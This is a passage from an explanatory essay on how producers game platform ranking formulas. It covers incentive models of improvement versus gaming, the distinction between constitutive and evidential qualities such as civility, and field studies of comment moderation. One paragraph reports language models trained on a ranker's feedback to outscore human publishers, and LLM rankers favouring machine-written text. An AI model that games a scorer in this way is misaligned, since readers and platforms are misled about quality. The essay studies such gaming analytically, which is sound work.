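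Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a class with a test and homework. Each unit of effort spent studying raises both marks by 2. A unit spent cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3, and a unit spent copying homework raises only the homework mark, by 3, so dishonesty is the faster way to raise either mark alone. But matching the gain in both marks from one unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in all. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore get students to do nothing but study. If the total were less than 1, no weighting would work.

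The substitutability, κ, of an activity the platform wants to encourage is the least effort that would produce at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on that activity. κ is never above 1 because the activity can always substitute for itself. If κ is below 1, a producer who responds optimally will put no effort into the activity under any monotone rule, meaning one that never lowers a score when features increase. If κ equals 1, some linear rule, meaning a weighted sum of the features, leads the producer to put all its effort into the activity. The producer's budget and the exact shape of each f_i affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

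A platform that fails to get improvement from a weighted sum therefore won't get it from a more elaborate monotone formula of the same features. It needs another feature that honest work produces along the way and that fakers have to produce separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest this for restaurant rankings. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors, so a ranking that balances the two gives owners more reason to improve the food.

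Their theorem is about one producer, but a platform normally applies one rule to thousands. If reporters at a village site find only one new detail an hour, reporting there earns 2 + w, so w must exceed 2 for reporting to beat padding at its original rate. A weight of 1 would then lead the *Courier* to report and the village site to pad. The case for simple formulas is also weaker with many producers. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a later extension of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model in which non-linear rules can do better than linear ones.

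Jin and colleagues apply the same test to a choice between improvement and gaming. A scoring rule can bring improvement only if at least one improvement activity costs less than every mix of gaming activities that produces the same features. Audits can create this condition by raising the cost of gaming. Jin and colleagues instead study subsidies that lower the cost of improvement.

The subsidy needed to make reporting as cheap as padding depends on how many links each earns per hour. Suppose an hour of staff time costs the *Courier* $30 and the platform rewards only links. If a padded link costs $7.50 and a reported one $15, the platform has to pay $15 towards each hour of reporting to make the two cost the same. Once the language model has doubled padding's yield, a padded link costs $3.75 and the subsidy rises to $22.50. This calculation assumes that the money goes to reporting and not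 padding. A platform might ensure this by paying for something only a reporter would use, such as access to court records. Subsidies may also not help those who need them most. Jin and colleagues prove that when one group faces higher costs but is otherwise the same, a decision-maker who subsidises out of self-interest will widen the gap in how much the two groups improve.

### Effort that lasts

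So far we have assumed that an hour of reporting helps only with the current story. But the reporter also gains a contact at the bus company and some idea of how tenders work, which make the next story easier to report, while padding doesn't help with later stories. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that this difference can make honest effort worthwhile even when gaming is easier today.

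Let c+ be the cost of raising quality by one unit and c− the cost of faking one unit. A share γ of any real gain survives into the next period, and the producer values next period's money at a fraction β of today's. A unit of real quality costs c+ now but saves γc+ next period, which is worth βγc+ now, so its long-run cost is (1 − βγ)c+. A producer never chooses improvement if this is greater than c−. If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8, the long-run cost is 0.28c+, so the producer may choose improvement even if it initially costs three and a half times as much as faking. If β is zero, the later saving is worth nothing to the producer, who compares only today's costs.

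Producers can improve if doing so takes little enough effort in the long run, but whether they do also depends on where the platform sets its standards. Huang and colleagues model a ladder of levels with rising rewards, where each assessment promotes a producer, relegates it or leaves it in place. They analyse the two-level case in detail. If the bar between the levels is moderately high, producers just below it improve, those further away cheat, and those furthest away do nothing. If it is very high, those within reach cheat and nobody improves. A very low bar can also fail when the higher level itself helps producers get better, as a "trusted" label might help a site recruit good reporters. Producers then improve a little at most, fake the rest, and rely on the promotion to improve them later. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable series of steps lets a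 producer climb to any level by honest effort alone.

All this depends on how much producers value future profit. In a companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) find that producers who maximise only their immediate profit always game when gaming is cheaper than improving, and that some series of tests let completely unqualified producers climb very high. If thresholds rise gradually, never gaming can be more profitable in the long run than never improving. That long-run profit matters to a local newspaper that expects to be around in ten years, but hardly at all to an anonymous page set up to earn advertising money for a month.

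A platform that is slow to notice quality can also discourage it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that recommends producers on their past record, because it can't judge new content until users have seen it. Standard learning algorithms give each new observation less weight as the record grows, so new work comes to have little effect on later recommendations. Hu and colleagues prove that effort then shrinks towards zero. If the cost of content rises with the square of the effort, the most effort any producer will make at round 10,000 is about a tenth of the maximum at round 100. Producers cut their effort because the reward is too small and comes too late, not because they are gaming the ranking. Algorithms that punish low-quality content keep effort from shrinking to zero.

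### Good content with tricks in it

In the padding example, faking takes time away from honest work, but many producers do both in one item. A careful investigation may run under a lurid headline. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) argue in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that we should expect this combination on a platform that ranks by engagement.

In their model, creators compete for a reader by choosing how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into an item. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. But readers dislike tricks and ignore an item if it is worth less to them than doing something else. In one example, the item's value to the reader is

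quality − tricks/t + α

where t is the reader's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of an item with no effort of either kind. If both are 1, a post with three units of sensationalism needs at least two units of quality to keep its reader, and a post with five needs four. Creators add tricks until readers are about to leave, and can add more only by making the content better as well. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, content with more tricks has at least as much quality, provided that readers are equally tolerant and tricks cost something. When tolerance varies, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same type of reader but not necessarily across all posts. A lurid headline is therefore poor evidence that the article under it is bad.

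They looked for the pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about posts in their feeds, measuring tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of favourites. The correlation was positive but weak, at .131 in the engagement-ranked feed and .086 in the chronological one. For non-political posts in the chronological feed it was .004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Favourites are a doubtful measure of quality, since people also favourite an angry post because they share the anger. The survey fits the theory, but the correlations would look much the same if anger attracted favourites regardless of quality.

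In the model, making tricks take more effort can also lower the average quality of what people read. Suppose α is 0 and t is 1, so that every unit of tricks needs a matching unit of quality, and winning the reader is worth one unit of effort to a creator. If tricks take no effort, the creator can put up to one unit of effort into quality. If a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the same total effort produces only two-thirds of a unit of each. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may raise quality by publishing their formulas, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

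That advice does not seem to apply to the *Courier*, where making padding slower would have helped, because readers react differently to padding than to clickbait. Readers who dislike clickbait can see it and leave, so the creator has to offer something in return. Hardly anyone checks whether a link supports the sentence it is attached to, so the *Courier* can pad an article without losing readers and does not need to compensate with better reporting. The result concerns platforms that rank by engagement. If a platform could rank directly by quality, creators in the model would use no tricks, and if all readers were equally tolerant, the quality of what people read would be at least as high. But Immorlica and colleagues point out that a platform often cannot observe quality directly.

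### When nobody knows the rates

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the platform knows how effort turns into features and that producers respond optimally. A real platform can see links but not the hours spent getting them. If it believes that padding yields four links an hour and sets w at 1, when the true figure is already six, it will reward padding without knowing it. Most producers don't know the weights either, so they can't calculate their best response as the models assume.

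Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues at the Technion in Israel have studied what authors do in that position by running ranking competitions. Students edit documents to rank higher for a search query, without seeing the ranking formula. After each round they see the new ranking and one another's documents, and edit again. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier contests, in which students tended to copy content from the highest-ranked documents. Copying makes sense when past rankings are the only evidence of what the formula favours, and a game-theoretic analysis by Raifer and colleagues found that it leads to an equilibrium. But it also leads to herding, which can reduce the amount of relevant content for a query.

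*Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) found the same imitation when students competed on several queries at once, and more of it when the rules barred generative AI tools. There is some sign of it outside the laboratory too. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that real web pages changed over time in much the same way as the students' documents, though there was no direct evidence that the pages' authors were trying to rank for the queries studied.

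A student who copies a useful fact from the top document may improve a thin page rather than merely mimic the winner, but copying only its vocabulary probably doesn't improve the page. The competitions are not designed to show how often authors make content worse, because this line of research concentrates on "white-hat" edits, as *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) explains. Such edits do not degrade quality, which is a weaker standard than improving it. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2020) presents a bot that swaps passages in a document to raise its rank while keeping its quality steady, and the bot compared well with human editors on both. Search professionals would call this legitimate, but if the rank rises and the quality stays the same, it is gaming by the causal definition, even if no reader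 is worse off.

Mordo and colleagues repeated the contests with language models writing the documents. Each competition had 30 queries and ran for 30 rounds, with four or five players per query. All the players in a competition were the same small model, such as Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The documents lost more of their diversity than those in an earlier contest among students, even though the researchers had instructed the models not to copy. The choice of model affected the outcome more than the choice of ranking function did.

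The comparison with students isn't quite fair, because the students played only seven rounds and were different people, while the personas shared one model. Some of the sameness may come from that shared model rather than from competition for rank. But producers on a real platform may well share a model too. If several outlets in Eastport use the same model to rewrite their stories, their articles could converge without any copying, and changing the platform's weights might do little to stop it.

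Language models are also getting better at ranking contests. Given only a few examples, they could already match human publishers in a single round, and *RLRF* (2025) reports that they do better still when trained on a ranker's own feedback. If a producer can train a model this way against a sourcing classifier, padding will become more effective until the classifier changes. A platform that uses a language model as its rater may have another problem, since *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites research showing that such rankers favour text written by language models. A reporter's own story on the bus contract could then score lower than a machine-written rewrite of the press release.

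Results about equilibrium also assume that producers eventually stop adjusting. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers competing for citations in AI-generated answers. It assumes only that whenever some publishers can do better by changing their content, one of them makes such a change, though not necessarily the best one. When only the closest match to the answer gets credit, these changes may never stop. If feeds behave similarly, the *Courier* and its rivals could keep rewriting in response to one another indefinitely, and a platform might find its sites reporting in March and padding in June under the same weights.

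## Qualities that consist in how a text reads

Producers fake good sourcing because looking well sourced can take less work than being well sourced. Other qualities, such as readability, can't be faked this way. Suppose the *Courier*'s editor hears that the platform rewards readable prose and rewrites the bus story in plain sentences that a twelve-year-old can follow. Even if the editor cares only about rank, the story is now readable, because "readable" just means easy to follow.

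A constitutive construct, such as readability, is a quality that consists in how the content reads or behaves, so a producer who imitates it fully has achieved it. An evidential construct, such as accuracy, is a quality that visible features only indicate, so a text can have all of those features and still lack the quality. For example, a story with the wrong price can look exactly like a story with the right one.

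One can classify a quality by holding the text and its setting fixed, varying everything behind the text, and checking whether the quality changes. The setting is whatever someone reading the text where it appears can take into account, such as the earlier comments in a thread, the audience, and the local conventions of politeness. The things behind the text are the author's motives and beliefs, the research, and the facts that the text describes. The quality is constitutive if none of these things can change it, and at least partly evidential if any of them can.

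We have to vary the facts as well as the research because reporters sometimes guess right. A reporter who correctly guesses the price of the bus contract publishes the same accurate figure as one who read the contract. If we varied only the research, accuracy would stay the same and we would wrongly class it with readability. But if we vary the price in the contract, the same sentence becomes false.

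### Six qualities under the test

| Quality | A change behind the same text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | The editor simplified the story for rank, not for readers | No change |
| Disclosure of ownership | The family named as the owner has sold the site | The site still names an owner, but the wrong one |
| Attribution | The spokesman never spoke the words in the quotation | Readers still see who gets the credit, but the credit is false |
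| Balance | Nearly all experts agree, though the story quotes two on each side | Each side still gets equal space, but the story misrepresents expert opinion |
| Accuracy | The contract gives a different price | The story is now wrong |
| Civility | The commenter secretly despises the person addressed | Philosophers disagree |

Disclosure, attribution and balance are only partly visible on the page. Any reader can see whether the *Courier* names its owner, but only a company register will show whether the name is right. A platform that gives disclosure a single score will probably measure the visible part and report the score as if it covered both. It would do better to score the two parts separately. A site that adds its owner's name to rank higher has then still improved on the first part, and the platform knows that it has yet to check the second. Attribution and balance can be split the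 same way, and citation padding and false balance exploit the part that is not on the page.

Even readability depends on who is reading. A page about tender law may be easy for lawyers and impossible for parents who want to know when the school bus comes, so a platform has to decide which readers it cares about before it can measure it.

### Parts and symptoms

*Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (Bollen and Lennox, 1991) sets out the consequences of a related distinction in measurement theory, between formative and reflective indicators. Formative indicators make up the construct being measured. Researchers often define socioeconomic status as a combination of income, education and occupation, so a large pay rise in itself raises a person's status. Reflective indicators are effects of the construct. An outgoing person tends to agree with the questionnaire item "I enjoy parties", but a shy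 applicant for a sales job can also agree with it without becoming outgoing.

Reflective indicators of the same construct should correlate, because the construct causes them all, and a researcher can usually drop one without changing what the rest measure. Formative indicators need not correlate, and dropping one removes part of the construct. Suppose a platform defines civility as avoiding insults and answering what the other person said, and finds that the two hardly correlate among its comments. If both are parts of civility, the platform needs both, and the low correlation shows only that many commenters do one without the other. A standard check of internal consistency would still suggest that one of them is a bad indicator.

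In the example from Miller and colleagues, accuracy causes visible sourcing, so visible sourcing is a reflective indicator. Rewarding it made sites more accurate only where checking or linking reduced the work of doing the other. When a producer raises a formative indicator and leaves the others unchanged, the construct rises even without such a saving.

Denny Borsboom argues in *Measuring the Mind* (2005) that researchers who use a reflective model must assume that the attribute exists independently of the measurement and causes differences in the indicators. A formative construct may be only a useful summary that researchers have put together. A platform that defines civility by its parts is therefore partly deciding what civility will mean there, and it can't defend its list of parts with data alone.

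A construct is constitutive only if all its parts are in the text and its setting, so having formative indicators is not enough. A platform could define thorough research as the number of hours spent, documents read and people telephoned. These indicators are formative because they make up thoroughness rather than result from it, but none of them is in the text or its setting, and a producer can lie about all three.

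### Two gaps between score and quality

A producer can still game a constitutive construct, because the platform ranks by the score and the score can be wrong. Call the quality Q, the score S, and the performance P, meaning how good the text would seem to a competent reader who knew the setting and nothing else. If all three use the same scale, then

S − Q = (S − P) + (P − Q)

Suppose the classifier gives the *Courier*'s rewritten press release 0.9 for sourcing. A careful assessor who sees only the page gives it 0.8, and one who has also seen the contract gives it 0.2. The classifier's score is 0.7 too high, but a better classifier of the text could remove only 0.1 of that. The other 0.6 is the gap between performance and quality, and reading the page more carefully can't reduce it.

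A classifier that rewards thanks and penalizes swear words might score the comment "Thank you for sharing. It must be hard to think with so little to do it with" 0.9 for civility, while any competent reader would give it perhaps 0.1. If civility is constitutive, P equals Q, and the whole error of 0.8 lies between score and performance. The commenter has fooled the classifier without performing civility. A better rater could correct the error from the same words, without learning anything about the commenter.

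Readability formulas show how wide this gap can be even for a simple quality. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Splitting every thirty-word sentence into three ten-word pieces raises the score by 20.3 points, even if the pieces make no sense. Shuffling the words within each sentence makes the text unreadable but doesn't change the score.

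The gap between score and performance never closes by itself, because producers who write for the score look for whatever the classifier misreads. Lawmakers faced the same problem long before classifiers existed. In The Immanent Frame's *Mere Civility* (2017), the political theorist Teresa Bejan describes the Maryland Toleration Act of 1649, which banned seventeen offensive names, including "Puritan" and "popish priest", along with any other term used reproachfully about religion. The list of names works like a keyword filter. The extra clause covers insults that are not on the list, but somebody has to judge what counts as a reproach.

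### Whether civility is conduct or attitude

Civility is the hardest of the six qualities to classify because philosophers disagree about whether people can be civil without meaning it. In *The Virtue of Civility*, Calhoun (2000) treats it as a basic virtue of social life that moral philosophers have neglected. Love (2017) summarises Calhoun's view as being that civility consists in displays of respect, tolerance or considerateness that communicate something morally significant to other people. Since other people can see these displays, civility on this view seems to consist in how a text reads. Love prefers a narrower view, on which people are civil when they dispute one another's ideas in ways that respect each person's intrinsic worth.

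Buss (1999) argues in *Appearing Respectful* that even mere display has a good deal of moral value. People acknowledge one another's dignity indirectly when they let other people's interests limit what they do, for instance by not cheating them. They acknowledge it directly by being courteous, which is in effect a way of saying "I respect you." Buss imagines a community in which nobody ever violates anyone's rights or fears that others will. Its members could still treat one another disrespectfully, for instance by examining their fingernails whenever somebody tried to talk to them. Respect must therefore require more than leaving people free to pursue their own aims.

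Buss uses an example from David Hume to answer a sceptic who says this community lacks only pleasantness. A Spanish host leaves his house before his guest to signal that the guest is now its master, while in other countries the host leaves last. A guest who doesn't know the custom gets no pleasure from it and may take offence. The pleasure therefore comes from what the gesture expresses. The same gesture can be a courtesy or a slight depending on the setting, so the test has to hold the setting fixed as well as the words.

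But Buss also writes that treating people with respect means acknowledging their dignity, and doing so because they have it. A commenter who is courteous only to rank higher appears respectful, which Buss thinks essential, but does not meet this condition on motive. Her account therefore divides the construct, much as ownership disclosure divides, into courtesy, which is in the text and its setting, and respect in the full sense, which depends partly on why the person wrote the text.

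Bejan's own ideal is less demanding. The model in *Mere Civility* is Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who did the minimum that local rules of respectful behaviour required, sometimes with contempt. Williams thought many of his neighbours badly wrong about God and kept trying to convert them, but he tolerated them and their incivility. On this view, a commenter who despises an opponent but keeps to the rules is civil, so civility again consists in how the comment reads.

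As Bejan tells it in *The Immanent Frame*, John Locke asked for more. He wanted disagreement to be sincere, mutually respectful and reasonable, and he excluded Catholics, atheists and the intolerant from toleration. If civility requires sincerity, it is evidential, because two people can write the same words and only one of them may mean them. A platform that adopted this standard would have to judge sincerity by what it knew or assumed about the commenter rather than by the comment itself, and unpopular groups would probably fare worst. In *The Politics of Sincerity*, Markovits asks whether too much faith in sincerity might also hinder deliberation and make public life less democratic.

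People can meet the minimal standard without ever having a useful conversation. Two commenters meet it if they avoid insults but ignore each other's arguments. A platform can ask for more without asking for sincerity, because readers can also see in the thread whether someone answers an opponent's actual point or grants that part of it is right.

These accounts support a workable definition of civility for ranking, which is how a comment addresses and speaks of people, as informed readers in that setting would understand it. Civility is then constitutive, meaning that it consists in how the text reads. Sincere respect is a separate, evidential construct, because the text can only be evidence of it. Someone still has to decide who counts as an informed reader. Bejan notes that what people call uncivil tends to depend on their own position, and that Maryland's prosecutions of incivility were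 hard to tell from persecution. If a platform's raters all come from one group, its civility scores may instead measure how well comments follow that group's manners.

### Politeness that nobody believes

Immanuel Kant, famous for condemning lies, defended insincere politeness. *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology* (Cohen, 2008) examines his thought experiment about rational beings on another planet who can only think aloud. Kant wrote that unless they were as pure as angels, it is hard to see how they could live in peace or respect one another. Humans manage it partly because they can keep their thoughts to themselves. Warm words and compliments may not be completely truthful, but Kant held that they deceive nobody, because everyone knows how to take them.

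In *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*, Gregory explains the distinction between illusion and deception on which this defence rests. An illusion persists even when people know it is one, as when the figures in a painting still seem to walk about after the viewer has remembered that they are paint. A deception ends once it is discovered, as when someone who took a lifelike statue for a person learns that it is a statue. Kant thought politeness was an illusion in this sense. He also thought that people who love the appearance of goodness may come to love goodness itself, but that is a psychological prediction and needs its own evidence.

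Kant's defence depends on everyone knowing how to interpret the polite words. Regular commenters may know that "I'd love to hear your reasoning" is often a formality, but a newcomer may take it literally and spend an hour writing out their reasoning. As Cohen explains, Kant thought pretence becomes deception when people use it to mislead.

The political theorist Jon Elster makes a similar case for insincere arguments. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes what Elster calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Even purely selfish speakers may have to argue impartially, because they need to persuade people with no stake in the matter. For example, large parties that want majority voting talk about the country's need for stable government, and small parties that want proportional voting talk about broad representation. Speakers also find it harder to back away from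 a principle once they have appealed to it in public. Insincere arguments can therefore lead to agreements that serve the general interest.

Elster also describes the drawbacks. In the French constituent assembly of 1789, which debated in public, speakers always appealed to the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions because they feared reprisals. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, and its records show both better discussion and harder bargaining. Public pressure thus changed what people said without reliably improving how they reasoned. If commenters respond to a civility score in the same way, they could become more courteous but less willing to say what they think.

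Elster adds that selfish appeals to the public interest depend on genuine ones, because they would be useless if the public interest never moved anyone. Courtesy might depend on sincerity in a similar way. One insincere "thank you" leaves the convention intact, but if readers came to believe that every "thank you" on a platform was there for the ranking, the words might stop expressing respect. Kant's view suggests a more hopeful outcome, since he thought politeness kept the peace even when everyone knew it was partly pretence. The test can't settle this, because it holds conventions fixed, and widespread gaming could change them.

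### Three hard cases

A commenter might write, in courteous sentences, that immigrants in Eastport are an inferior sort of people and should not be allowed to speak at council meetings. The contempt is in the text, so nobody needs to examine the commenter's motives. Buss holds that polite gestures are empty when the recipient can see that the person making them is acting harmfully, and her reasoning seems to extend to a comment that openly denies its readers' standing. Bejan's minimal standard tolerates contempt, so it might allow the comment. They disagree about which parts of the text matter, and a platform can settle this in its codebook, for example by scoring how a comment speaks of third parties as well as how it addresses its reader.

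If the same bigot writes only a polite comment about bus fares, the bigotry doesn't appear in the text. The comment is civil on the working definition, and would be rated lower only under a standard that requires sincerity. Coded language falls between these examples, because a phrase that sounds harmless to outsiders may be a plain insult to readers who know the code. A rater who misses the insult has failed to read the setting, and a rater who knows the code can correct the mistake. Veiled threats are similar. Elster notes that both sides at the American convention softened their threats by rephrasing them as warnings. A commenter who writes that people with such opinions "tend to get hurt around here" has phrased the comment as a warning, but the person addressed may have good reason to read it as a threat.

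A harder case is the feigned question, where a commenter politely asks an opponent for evidence only to wear them out. A curious person could post the same question in the same place, so the two questions are equally civil on the working definition. By the twentieth request for evidence that the opponent has already supplied, the setting has changed, and informed readers can see that the questions are inconsiderate. Raters can catch this only if they score the whole thread rather than each comment alone.

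A genuinely confused person might ask the same twenty questions. That thread would be just as tiring for the opponent and deserve the same civility score, although the person would deserve less blame. Curiosity is different because Jigsaw's definition includes the commenter's purpose, which is to understand. Taken literally, that makes curiosity evidential, and a classifier can detect only whether a question reads as curious.

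The recipient of an apology often cares about the motive. Suppose a commenter calls the *Courier*'s reporter a liar, learns that the reporter was right, and posts a full apology solely to recover a lost position in the thread. The commenter names the false accusation, withdraws it and makes no excuses. The philosopher J. L. Austin held in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that an insincere promise is an abuse of promising but still a promise, and an insincere apology seems to be an apology in the same sense. It clears the reporter's name in front of everyone who reads the thread. But the commenter wrote it without remorse, and the reporter may reasonably feel cheated on later learning why.

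"I'm sorry if anyone was offended" fails as an apology because it withdraws nothing, and readers can see that without knowing what the commenter felt. A classifier that rewards the word "sorry" might give it the same score as an apology that takes back an accusation.

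## Whether incentives make people more civil

If civility is a matter of how a comment reads, a platform can increase it by getting people to write differently, without changing what they think. Most of the field evidence on whether platforms can do this concerns penalties. Researchers look at what the author and other people write after a platform deletes or hides a comment.

### Deleting a comment and hiding it

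*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compares hiding comments with deleting them on Facebook, which does both. It analyses 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote between June and August 2022. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break Facebook's rules against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from other people unless they change a setting. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and sends the author a warning.

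Comments that score just above a threshold are nearly identical to those that score just below it, so comparing what follows them, a method called regression discontinuity, comes close to an experiment. The calculation has to allow for the fact that Facebook also deletes some comments below the threshold and leaves up some above it. Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of the comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above, and people whose comments scored just above it go on to break the rules 0.05 fewer times on average. Crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, so the average effect of one deletion is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

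First offenders who had a comment removed had 0.117 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the following week, a drop of about half from the average of 0.23 just below the threshold. They also wrote about a third fewer comments that week. Over four weeks, the drop in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the drop in violations remained.

In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later violations in the same thread by about 0.95, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The effect was nearly as large when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the original author's comments. They found no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything they measured.

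These figures count only the violating comments that Facebook caught, so a drop is hard to interpret. The count halves if a user writes half as many violating comments, but it also halves if the user writes just as many and words them so that Facebook catches half the share it did before. Evasion probably doesn't explain the change in other people's comments, because Facebook does not tell them about the deletion and so gives them no new reason to evade detection. For the same reason, their change cannot be a response to an incentive. More likely, their comments changed because one participant had left the quarrel.

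### Cooling down without help

Human moderators are harder to fool by rewording. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, moderators remove comments that are rude, hostile, or break other rules, such as by containing only a joke. They usually reply publicly with the reason, and a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban.

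*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) used moderators' delays to separate the effect of removing a comment from the effect of time. People may post their worst comment when they are angriest and then calm down by themselves, so just comparing what they write before and after a removal would be misleading. Suppose Ann's rude comment is removed after three hours and Ben's after four, and both post again between the third and fourth hours. Ann's new comment comes after her removal, while Ben's comes before his. If only Ann has calmed down by then, the removal probably made the difference, but if both have, time alone may explain it.

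The analysis included 775 pairs for comments in other threads and 1,139 for comments in the same thread. Removal reduced rule-breaking in both settings but did not detectably reduce swearing. A before-and-after comparison of 2,752 removals had shown a drop in swearing, but perhaps it would have fallen anyway.

People broke fewer rules, but they may not have become more civil. Some of the rules have nothing to do with civility, and swearing is a crude measure of it, since people can be rude in clean language. The paired comparison also looked only at the next comment by people who stayed. Those who had a comment removed were somewhat more likely to leave the forum, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had stayed.

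### Cleaner feeds at Nextdoor

Nextdoor is a social network for neighbours, who join under their real names. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials there with 100,000 members each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments from half of the members, but only after somebody had reported them. By then many people had already read them, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, begun in November 2023, Perspective scored posts and comments for toxicity as soon as they appeared. Nextdoor kept those that scored 0.70 or more out of the test group's newsfeed, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

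Members with the filter did not visit, read or write significantly more or less than other members in either trial. They also wrote roughly as many offensive posts and comments as the others. The second trial is more informative because a weak filter could have explained the first result.

But both trials randomised readers. Members of the test group saw a cleaner feed, while their own rude comments lost no more of their audience than the control group's did. The trials therefore tested whether people post offensive content less often when they see less of it, not whether they do so when such content loses them readers, which is the effect a civility ranking would rely on.

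The filter also had little to remove. During the 60 days of the second trial, members without it viewed an average of about 148 posts, of which 0.085 were offensive. So few members wrote anything offensive that even a large change would have been hard to detect. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments in the first trial, that is about 0.007 comments per member, more than half of the average of 0.012, so a fall of a third could have gone undetected.

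Another experiment, on platforms with more abuse, did find a change. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them, removing about 7% of everything they would have seen. The average toxicity of what these users wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

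*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) suggests why the results might differ. When the experiment turned off personalised recommendations, users who had previously seen the most toxic content shared 0.69% less of it for each 1% fall in exposure. Users who had seen the least shared only 0.08% less. Most Nextdoor members would be closer to the second group.

### Talking to people who post abuse

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade people to be more civil. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite people who had just had a toxic comment removed to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. About 12% (893 people) agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation.

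The 553 conversations often went well. The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and 29% of these conversations turned hostile. Later chatbots opened with a broader question, such as what makes an online discussion productive. The share that turned hostile then fell to 11%, and 34% of the conversations included some self-reflection. Several people thanked the chatbot or promised to do better.

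Over the next four weeks, those who had talked to a chatbot were no less toxic than the control group and no less likely to have another comment removed, even though the transcripts alone would have made the project look like a success. Foote and colleagues suggest that some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and that others may have meant what they said but failed to follow through. People with a more toxic history also tended to have more hostile conversations, so those who reflected most may have had the least to change.

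### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things, and in only some of them did the author know about it.

| Study | What the treatment changed | Did authors know? | Follow-up | What they wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, deletion | The author's comment came down | Yes, from a warning | Up to 28 days | Fewer detected violations |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, hiding | The author's comment lost readers | No | Up to 28 days | No clear change |
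| Srinivasan and colleagues | The author's comment came down | Yes, usually with a reason | The next comment | Fewer violations, no clear change in swearing |
| Grüning and Katsaros | What members saw | No | 30 and 60 days | No clear change |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | What users saw | Not when it began | Six weeks | Less toxic posts |
| Foote and colleagues | A private conversation | Yes | Four weeks | No clear change |

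Grüning and Katsaros think notice matters most. Facebook warns people when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one, and people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. This is plausible, but the two penalties differ in other ways. Facebook hides milder comments, and it suspends repeat offenders for a day when it deletes another of their comments. ChangeMyView's explanations likewise come with the threat of a ban. Either the information or the threat could have changed what people wrote.

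The chatbots gave people information but no new threat, and behaviour didn't change. Everyone in the control group had also had a comment removed, so the trial tested only what a conversation adds to a removal, and it doesn't show that information is useless. Other experiments found that simpler messages help. Grüning and Katsaros describe a randomised trial on Twitter in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply made people less likely to send it and less likely to write others later. They also describe an earlier Nextdoor experiment by Kim, McDonald and colleagues, in which showing one screen of guidelines to people joining a group reduced the number of comments that members reported.

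In an experiment described in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported a random selection of hateful tweets to Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who posted them did not become less active or less likely to post hate again. According to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), there was also no evidence that their tweets became less toxic. These results count against the idea that removal reliably improves behaviour, but not decisively, because Twitter did not remove every reported tweet. An average over all the reported users could hide an effect on those whose tweets were removed.

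Notifying authors matters for ranking because a drop in rank is much more like hiding a comment than deleting it. A news site that checks its traffic every morning may work out that the platform now favours civil articles, but somebody who comments twice a month probably won't. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell authors when they remove or demote content, so a platform there may have to give commenters the information that commenters in the hiding studies did not get.

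### Raising the score without the civility

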